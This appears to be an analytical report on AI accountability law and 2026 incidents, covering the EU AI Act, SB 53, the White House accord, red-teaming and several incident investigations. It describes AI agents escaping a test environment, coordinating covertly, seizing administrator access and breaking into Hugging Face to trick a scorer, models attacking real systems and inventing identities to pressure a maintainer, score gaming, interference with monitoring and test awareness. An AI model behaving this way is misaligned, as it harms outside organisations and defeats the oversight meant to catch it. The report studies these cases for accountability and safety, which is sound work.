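Many of the Act's duties have not started. In June 2026 the EU postponed those for high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards that providers need were late. These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as judging creditworthiness, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The duties of model developers took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break them, and chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine.

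For at least another year, the Act mainly binds model developers, who have to test, document and report. The companies that know the setting in which a system is used have few duties under the Act, although other laws, such as consumer protection, still apply to them. This is awkward because the scheme relies on both the developers' knowledge of the model and these companies' knowledge of the setting.

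### California and the White House

American rules also concentrate on model developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It also protects safety staff who report dangers. The heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report, in which they disclose, among other things, whether outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

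SB 53 holds a company to its own published plan but lets the company decide which tests to run and how much risk is too much, so a vague plan is easier to follow than a strict one. The law covers extreme risks, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act singles out large developers. Gardhouse and colleagues see an advantage in this, because regulators do not have to decide what each system is for, but smaller companies with highly capable agents may escape the rules.

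*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" in the accord means AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and *alignment*, meaning whether a model behaves as its makers intend, to give oversight staff enough power to prevent models from hacking, to accept outside assessments, and to have an independent board committee review progress. The promise about staff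 is the most interesting because it concerns decision rights, which many safety rules leave out.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, The Jerusalem Post reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

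Oddly, these dates mean auditors could begin work a month before a company has any minimum standards for them to check. They also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each company hires its own auditor, which may not want to upset the client. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but the law sets standards for their work and penalties for doing it badly.

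The accord may still get Meta to accept outside scrutiny, which the European rules have not done. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code but signed the accord, so it has now promised this, though on much looser terms.

### The duties side by side

In this table, "2027" marks a duty that applies only to high-risk systems and will not start before December 2027. Entries from the Berkeley profile, the Code and the accord are voluntary.

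| Duty | Model developer | System provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Red-team models with systemic risk (AI Act, Article 55); use outside evaluators (Code of Practice) | Test the system for risks (AI Act, Article 9; 2027) | Assess the risks of its own setting (Barrett and colleagues) |
| Monitoring | Watch the model after release (Code of Practice); monitor its alignment (White House accord) | Collect and study data on the system in use (AI Act, Article 72; 2027) | Watch the system as the instructions describe (AI Act, Article 26; 2027) |
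| Mitigation | Hold back or restrict a model with unacceptable risk (Code of Practice); follow its published plan (SB 53) | Correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules (AI Act, Article 20; 2027) | Suspend the system if it poses a risk (AI Act, Article 26; 2027) |
| Passing on information | Explain the model's abilities and limits to firms that build on it (AI Act, Article 53); publish a report on each new model (SB 53) | Give deployers instructions for use (AI Act, Article 13; 2027) | Tell the provider about risks (AI Act, Article 26; 2027); report flaws to the model developer (Barrett and colleagues) |

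Nearly all of today's legally binding duties are in the developer's column. The only red-teaming entry for deployers is voluntary, although the bank could have found its system's wrong answer with an afternoon of testing.

### The bank's assistant under these rules

The Berkeley rule works well for the causes of the wrong answer. Only the bank could see the old leaflet, so it was the bank's job to remove it. The bank also controlled the handover to staff. The model developer and the software firm could both have tested for the tendency to ignore conflicting documents, and the firm should have tested again after fine-tuning.

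The EU Act handles this case less well, even for a bank in Dublin in 2028. An assistant that only explains charges is not high-risk, so the Act doesn't require the bank to monitor it or the software firm to test it. That may be reasonable for a law that reserves its strictest rules for the most serious harms, but it leaves the bank and the firm to divide most of the duties by contract.

It also breaks the flow of information. Before switching off the handover, the manager needed to know how often the assistant would give a confident answer from conflicting documents. Suppose the model developer had tested the model on 1,000 pairs of conflicting documents and found that it mentioned the conflict in only 300. Anyone who knew that figure would hesitate to let the assistant answer mortgage questions on its own. The Act requires the developer to explain the model's limits to the software firm,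 but it doesn't require the firm to tell the bank, because the duty to supply instructions for use covers only high-risk systems.

The bank could have run such a test itself, but only if it had known to test with conflicting documents. The developer might also have met its duty by disclosing something vaguer than the figure, such as a warning that the model "may sometimes be inaccurate", which the manager could not have used. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's disclosure rules are too general to support close oversight of agents, and the same seems true of a simple assistant. A contract could close this gap by requiring the firm to pass on test results and to tell the bank whenever the developer replaces the model, so that the bank knows when to check its charges again.

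Even when a system is high-risk, neither party may be clearly responsible for some other duties. Suppose the software firm sells the bank a separate tool that recommends which mortgage applications to refuse. The firm must make human oversight possible, either by building it into the tool or by specifying measures for the bank to carry out. It chooses the second option and tells the bank to set up a system that compares refusals across groups of applicants and sends unusual patterns to a trained reviewer. The bank must follow instructions and appoint competent people, but Gardhouse and colleagues think this general duty does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight. If nobody builds the comparison system, the bank can argue that the law did not require it to, and the firm has already met its own duty by specifying one.

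The gap is probably narrower for simple measures. A bank that ignored an instruction to have a person read every refusal would find it hard to argue that it had complied. But the measures that work are often complex, as the example of the clerk with her 50 conversations shows.

### How far the EU rules fit agents

Agents make it harder to say in advance what a system will do and who controls it. Gardhouse and colleagues begin with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's office. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Months later, with newer models and better oversight tools, it did much better there. Those results did not predict how the same system would then perform at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave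 away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

The Act's strictest duties depend on a system's intended purpose, which is often unclear for an agent that can do almost any office task. Even before agents were common, experts who examined 106 uses of AI could not firmly classify nearly 40% of them. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would help by treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in all its materials. A bare disclaimer would not be enough if those uses were feasible and foreseeable.

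The required tests fit agents poorly too. A provider can measure the accuracy of a system that reads X-rays, because each image has a right answer. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance need, fairness and local policy, and no single allocation is correct. The oversight rules assume a person can follow what the system is doing and halt it in a safe state. If an agent has already sent a payment or deleted a file, stopping it may not undo the damage.

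The Act defines no role for some companies that have real control. Agents depend on tools such as payment services and databases, whose suppliers are usually neither model developers nor system providers. The Act leaves these suppliers' duties mainly to contracts. In the PocketOS case, the Berkeley rule, read broadly, would call for the cloud company to keep deleted data for a few days, while the EU Act would probably impose no duty on it.

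These criticisms are based on a reading of the law, since the high-risk duties have not started and no regulator has enforced them. They also apply less to the Code of Practice, which requires developers to test models as agents. The worry about enforcement is easier to check, using figures on staffing and pay. In late 2025 the AI Office reportedly had 125 staff for all its work, while METR, a private organisation that tests advanced models mostly for risks from agents, had 30 for that work alone. The Office pays senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. As a first step, Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the Office or a similar body pool the information that companies already have to report, because no single company can see what happens when several firms' agents interact.

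## Design or individual decision: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The bank's case is hard to judge partly because three companies each supplied or configured a piece of the assistant. The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, the best-documented AI failure of 2026, is simpler. OpenAI trained the models, set up and ran the test, and gave the instructions, so it was the model developer, system provider, deployer and user at once. The remaining question is whether to blame the company's arrangements or the people who made particular decisions.

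In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells with more safeguards, and the other was a research prototype it did not intend to release. Running as agents, the models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to pass the test, and nobody had told them to attack the company. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected anything else it hosts for customers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

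### Warnings and decisions

Most of what outsiders know about the staff's decisions comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and going online without permission | OpenAI's account of these weeks mentions no response |
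| 27 June | After a security alert, responders found that agents in a hacking test were exchanging messages and using a shared system to reach other parts of the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared system | They took the system offline and cancelled the agents' credentials |
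| 7 July | Leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or what it meant | OpenAI resumed testing, with some new restrictions |
| 11–13 July | Nobody noticed the intrusion into Hugging Face | Testing continued |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were safe |
| 19–20 July | A third alert led responders to evidence that matched Hugging Face's | OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models and stopped the test |

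OpenAI announced its part in the break-in on 21 July and stopped training and running the prototype four days later. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

### The on-call advice as a personal mistake

Of all these decisions, the advice of 27 June looks most like one person's error. The alert was real, and responders had traced it to its source. They knew that agents were doing things the test did not call for. Stopping the test would have wasted some computing time and caused a delay, but OpenAI could have run it again later, whereas a break-in at another company cannot be undone.

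Engineers' professional codes would also favour stopping, since they put public safety ahead of an employer's convenience. A supporter of individual responsibility could add that companies keep someone on call for moments like this because no procedure covers everything.

In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security specialist Jake Williams calls the company's failure "nothing short of negligence". He is criticising the whole security team, which knew what the agents were exploiting but did not add enough monitoring to catch them doing it again. That fault is different from advising that a test may continue, and more people share it.

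The on-call staff meet some of the conditions for moral responsibility. They probably had a realistic alternative, since they could at least have advised stopping. They could foresee further trouble inside OpenAI, though perhaps not an attack on another company.

The weakest part of the case is causation, because nobody can know whether stopping the June test would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents that broke in belonged to tests that OpenAI started after 7 July, so stopping the June test would have prevented the break-in only if it had led to a proper inquiry before the next test. The events of 5 July suggest that it might not have. Responders had much worse news by then and shut down the shared system, but OpenAI was testing again two days later. The company had also trained the prototype during weeks when agents were already exchanging messages, and ending one test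 would not have undone anything the model had learned from that. Stopping in June might still have brought in more senior people, who might have asked better questions.

### The on-call advice as a result of the arrangements

Supporters of the design view can first point to missing context. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to do things that look like an attack, so responders who trace an alert to such a test may think it has an innocent explanation. A colleague who knew about the unauthorised internet access in May would have seen the June alert differently. OpenAI does not say whether the team that noticed the access told the on-call staff.

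Responders had found the message board by 27 June, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about it on 5 and 6 July, when OpenAI was preparing to test again. Someone may have neglected to tell them, or there may have been no rule requiring anyone to, because no one had decided that agents messaging each other counted as an incident.

OpenAI's plans support that second explanation. The company says that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that it is developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate. IANS likewise advises companies to decide in advance when unexpected behaviour by an agent becomes an incident.

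It also seems to have been unclear who had the authority to stop the test. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, but the company doesn't say whom they advised or who could have stopped the test against their advice. Its promised reforms include clarifying who may pause or end an activity, which suggests that not everyone knew this at the time.

OpenAI also had AI monitors that read an agent's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it used them mainly on agents that write code for its own staff and had not extended them to tests like this one. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the scale of OpenAI's operation, which runs thousands of such tasks in parallel, "explains (but does not excuse)" the lax monitoring.

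The evidence is stronger for the design explanation. A team in May, on-call staff in June and senior leaders in July all failed to recognise what was happening. One careless employee cannot account for that pattern, which is to be expected when the same conditions lead different people into the same mistake.

But people had created those conditions. Someone decided to run the models without the usual safeguards, for the defensible reason that OpenAI wanted to measure their full abilities, and someone left the tests outside the reasoning monitor's coverage. The decision to resume on 7 July deserves the most scrutiny, because whoever made it had two days to think and knew, or could have found out, that agents had just taken over a system inside the company. Better design was the main remedy, but individuals may still be to blame, most likely people more senior than the on-call staff.

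### Gaps in the public record

This judgement could change, because OpenAI has published little about how its staff reached their decisions. It has not said how many people gave the June advice, what instructions they had, or whether anyone disagreed. It also has not said who approved the restart or whether a deadline influenced them.

If the on-call staff had a written rule requiring them to stop the test and ignored it, the case for individual error would be much stronger. If they wanted to stop and a manager talked them out of it, the manager would be more to blame. An ordinary blameless review could establish whether either of these happened without publishing anyone's name.

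OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while IANS quotes the company as writing "should have", which is closer to an admission of fault. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) complained that OpenAI had reflected very little on its decision-making and safety culture. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the company also left out the instructions it gave the agents and did not answer a question about them. Those instructions could show whether the people who set up the test had told the agents what was off limits.

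### OpenAI's new response rules

OpenAI has since changed what happens after an alert:

1. AI monitors look for signs of misconduct in agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI is extending them to every activity in which a model can use tools, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when they find something worrying.
2. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment themselves.
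3. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Other parts were still plans when OpenAI published its report. The company was developing *severity triggers*, which specify how staff must respond to each kind of behaviour. It promised to name the teams responsible for each part of a response, but did not mention naming individuals. It also promised to decide who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart, and it was working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

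If OpenAI meets both 30-minute targets, staff will pause a dangerous test within about an hour of the first sign. That would have been useful in July, when the agents took just under 13 hours to get from their first foothold at Hugging Face to administrator control of several systems, according to a specialist quoted by IANS.

On 27 June the test continued because nobody had established that it was dangerous. Under the pause rule, staff stop a test unless they can show that the alert is false. Suppose that they receive 100 serious alerts in a month, 3 of them from agents that are about to do real harm, and that in half an hour they can show that 70 of the others are false. They then pause the remaining 30 tests, 27 of them unnecessarily, without having to work out which 3 are dangerous. If each pause costs $20,000, the total is $600,000, which is good value if the pauses prevent even one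 break-in that would have cost several million.

With 3,000 alerts a month and the same share in doubt, the pauses would cost $18 million. Staff would then feel pressure to call alerts false, and after hundreds of false alarms they might do so too readily. How well the rule works therefore depends on how accurate the monitors are.

It also depends on what "false" means. The June alert was not false, since the activity was real and responders had correctly identified its source. A tired employee could still have closed it by reasoning that hacking was expected in a hacking test. The severity triggers are meant to prevent this by requiring staff to escalate unauthorised coordination between agents even when they know which test it came from. For the June alert, the list of triggers would have mattered more than the 30-minute limit, but OpenAI had not finished writing it.

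So the rules mostly support individual judgement. Staff still decide whether an alert is false, but they have better information, clear permission to stop a test and a safe default when they are unsure. These meet much of what a personal duty requires, including some protection, because an employee who pauses an expensive test can cite the rule. Automatic termination would replace judgement only when nobody responds.

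The rules are weakest on restarts. OpenAI's most damaging mistake was probably resuming testing on 7 July, and who may approve a restart is one of the questions it had only promised to settle. Staff also cannot respond if the monitoring fails to alert them. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, writes that the company reported in October that agents working inside it had been able to interfere with its monitoring. OpenAI has since measured how well its safeguards work.

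### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the incident. Two employees of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published their findings on the same day as the company's own report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms:

- They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, of two days, and invited them back when they raised questions about the data.
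- They answered seven agreed questions about what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They could state whether it had removed anything important, and reported that it had not, apart from omissions they marked in the text.
- They took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

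They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Forlini reports that OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the hardest 22%. The impossible tasks were a latent condition in the test, since they did no harm until persistent agents responded by cheating.

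The investigators did not examine the staff's decisions. OpenAI had set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, which includes the on-call advice and the restart, but nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. In a summary of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists what the agreement excluded, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it investigated, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The investigators could therefore explain why hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why OpenAI's staff let the test continue.

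Some critics said the investigation was not independent at all, because OpenAI had chosen the subject, could edit the result and would decide whether to invite the same people next time. The investigators partly conceded the last point. They wrote in a footnote that they had been conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions. Others replied that a limited outside account was far better than OpenAI's account alone. The investigators also praised the company for sharing more than a thousand unedited records.

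The three investigators could not read so many long records in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They warned that this could weaken the findings (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*). OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied the tool and gave them free credits for the analysis.

The critics' objection is much more serious for conclusions about OpenAI's managers than for conclusions about the agents. The investigators had direct evidence of what the agents did, and their account is unflattering enough to suggest that OpenAI did not censor it heavily. They offer no evidence about the managers' conduct, so OpenAI cannot cite their report as clearing anyone. After the crash in Tempe, the NTSB chose its own questions and traced Uber's decisions about staffing and braking. No public body has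 done the same for AI tests. Before METR began its own investigation, it had called for independent inquiries into the root causes of incidents like this one, according to The Decoder.

### California's lawsuit

California is trying to obtain some of the missing information by legal means. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and demanded documents from OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC.

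The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and obstructed the state's investigation by sending little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

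The state relies on two laws. The first, California's Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as when a factory pollutes a river. Bonta argues that reckless testing of hacking models is a public nuisance because it endangers anyone whose computers are connected to the internet.

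The fines could be small, depending on how a court counts violations. The state seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, two defendants would owe $400,000, about the value of the credits that METR and Redwood used. If it counted every misled customer separately, the total would be much larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices. Its more important demand is probably a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests, because OpenAI could not abandon those changes as it could voluntary ones.

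The state mostly makes a design argument, but uses it to accuse the company. It blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It names no employee as a defendant, and nobody is asking the court to punish the on-call staff. The complaint does include 100 unnamed defendants, a common way in California to allow for adding people or companies later. To support its claim about culture, the state will need evidence it has not yet made public, such as messages in which managers chose speed over a known risk.

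The attack was foreseeable when OpenAI resumed testing, but less clearly so before then. OpenAI attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which would have been a reasonable description in early May. By 7 July, however, staff had seen agents go online without permission and take control of an internal system. They could not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but they could have predicted another escape, and fault depends on whether the kind of mistake was foreseeable.

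The state says in its complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. This simplification is questionable. According to OpenAI's report, the company's own alert on 19 July led it to contact Hugging Face, and the two companies then discovered that their evidence matched. OpenAI learned of the attack far too late on either version.

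OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Boone. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI adds that it notified the organisations affected.

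The reply somewhat weakens the claim about culture. If companies with different managers have the same problem, OpenAI's managers may not be unusually reckless. But the reply strengthens the claim of foreseeability, since a company can expect trouble that all its competitors have had. It is also a poor excuse for carelessness. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. California's case is not about negligence, as Hand's was, but a judge deciding whether a practice is unfair may still find his reasoning persuasive.

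OpenAI could also point out that Hugging Face's systems had weaknesses and that some of its users had left credentials exposed online. Both contributed to the break-in. The state answers that businesses and public bodies should not have to pay to defend themselves against a company's unsafe experiments. Calabresi's test supports the state, because OpenAI could have stopped one test far more cheaply than every organisation on the internet could have strengthened its defences.

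News reports up to late November mention no formal answer from OpenAI in court and no ruling. The latest, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), adds only that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over records of the June advice and the July restart. Meanwhile, the suit gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep staff from discussing either decision in public.

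## Who can anticipate bad behaviour: red-teaming and testing before release

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of their hacking skills. Developers run such tests to learn what a model can do, and what it might do unprompted, before customers depend on it. Saying that a company should have anticipated some undesirable behaviour means that a reasonable test would have revealed it. Responsibility therefore depends partly on what tests can reveal and who can run them.

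### How a red-team exercise runs

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 of the company's AI products by October 2024. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe how the team works and what it has learned.

The team first chooses which harms to test for, based on what the system can do and where people will use it. The same model is more dangerous when it summarises patients' medical records than when it helps someone write a story. This choice limits the rest of the testing. In the bank example, the software firm paid its testing company to look for leaked account details and abusive language, so the testers had no reason to ask about mortgage charges.

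Red-teaming needs testers with different kinds of expertise. Security specialists know how to attack software, but it may take a doctor to recognise dangerous medical advice and a native speaker to recognise a slur. Some exercises also call for emotional judgement, such as one in which Microsoft's team examined how a chatbot replied to people in distress.

Simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and some of the weaknesses testers find are outside the model. For example, one Microsoft product that processed videos was vulnerable because it contained outdated conventional software.

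Someone has to grade the test results. This is easy if the assistant reveals an account number, but harder if the fault is a pattern across many answers. Microsoft's testers asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary and a boss without specifying either person's gender. They had to look at many pictures because a single one couldn't prove bias.

After engineers repair the faults, testers check the system again, because a repair can fail or create a new fault. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a break-fix cycle and do not expect it to end. Their account is a good guide to where faults occur, but it gives no failure rates, and testers cannot count the faults they missed.

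A test that finds no faults is stronger evidence when testers have made more attempts. If an assistant gives a harmful answer to 1 question in 1,000, at random, testers who ask 300 questions have only a 26% chance of seeing one. They would need to ask about 3,000 for a 95% chance. But many faults are not random. The bank's assistant probably gave the same wrong answer to most people who asked about early repayment, so one well-chosen question could have exposed the fault.

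### Eight models in 100 scenarios

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a large red-team study in 2026 after one of its own tests had gone wrong. The researchers wanted to find out whether a model struggling with a hacking exercise would attack someone uninvolved in it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

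The researchers generated 100 scenarios. Each gave the model a target it was allowed to attack and a summary of earlier attempts that had failed. Everything outside the model was simulated, so it could not harm anyone, and they switched off the filters that normally block hacking. They graded each run by how far the model went, from looking into an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code to them.

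| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its written reasoning for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
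| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because an attack would have been wrong, and GPT-5.5 mostly because it would have been difficult. GPT-5.5 might therefore do worse where attacking is easier, and a tester who recorded only the final score would miss that risk.

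Test results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and nobody knows what it would have done if it had thought they were real. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's newer models raised it much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say whether those models have better dispositions or are better at recognising this kind of test.

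Even so, the method has worked as an early warning. AISI used it on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model, and found more unsanctioned attacks than with OpenAI's earlier models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI knew to look for these attacks because of earlier real incidents.

### What each party can find

A model developer can catch a fault while the model is still learning it. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, apparently to get a better score. They threw away three days of training and changed the tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a month-long freeze that spring, when staff flagged more than 10% of the company's training tasks for problems such as being impossible to complete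 or rewarding a model for cheating. No customer or outside evaluator could have found those problems by talking to the finished model.

A system provider can test the parts it adds, such as filters, instructions and ordinary software like Microsoft's outdated component. It should also repeat some of the developer's tests after fine-tuning.

Only the deployer can test the system with its own documents, staff and customers. New York City could have done this with its MyCity chatbot, and the bank with its assistant. A deployer can run such tests without knowing how the model works.

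An outside evaluator can run the same tests on rival companies' models and publish results that a developer might prefer not to disclose. But it needs the developer's cooperation. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports one case in which AISI did not get a new model before release. Access can also be limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluator METR by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assesses Anthropic's account of its own risks using that account alone. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, although it removed nothing.

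### A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular

Outside evaluators can also create dangers. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check whether its Claude models had ever reached the internet from tests that were supposed to run offline. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests for AI developers, had built the tests involved in all three incidents.

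Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither company knew. The instructions also did not limit where a model could look for the data it had to find.

Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database, which held several hundred rows of data, after mistaking the company for a fictional one that Irregular had given the same name. Mythos 5 published malicious software that then ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

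The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and nobody noticed it for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified the incidents by 24 July. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything.

Either company could have prevented this by checking the connection before the tests began. Anthropic lists that check among several that both sides could have made, but does not say which company was supposed to do it. Perhaps each assumed the other had done it. Irregular has said less in public. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* quotes Irregular as saying that recent discoveries have pushed the industry to investigate such incidents more deeply, and reports that the company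 will publish a white paper.

### From operational failure to misaligned behaviour

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to a test.) The models had false information about their surroundings, and it was arguably reasonable for them to treat it as true.

Anthropic changed its mind in September. While gathering records for METR, it had found runs that its first search missed, and among them was a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Irregular had built that test too. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of tests, training and other activity. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported that this search found the same four incidents and nothing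 else as serious.

Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record of the task, each time making it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge that someone might get hurt, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

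Anthropic identified two faults in its models from this: *biased reasoning*, or reading evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and *recklessness*, a willingness to cause harm in order to finish a task. Opus 4.7 was more plainly reckless, because it recognised that the company was real and assumed without checking that it was a permitted target. Anthropic wrote of its July account that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

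Under the new diagnosis, closing the open connection, which Anthropic and Irregular could do together, is not a complete repair. The models also tend to explain away evidence, a tendency they would keep in any setting and that only Anthropic can train out. The September account is more convincing than the July one because it rests on experiments, whereas the July account relied largely on the models' own explanations of their conduct. The people who ran the tests still bear some responsibility, since Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the connection had been closed.

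### The UK institute's test

UK AISI had its own incident that same month. According to its *Incident Report*, however, the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their developers' filters against hacking to measure what a capable attacker could do.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. It invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

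The activity went on for about three days because nobody was watching the test itself. A general security alert revealed it on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

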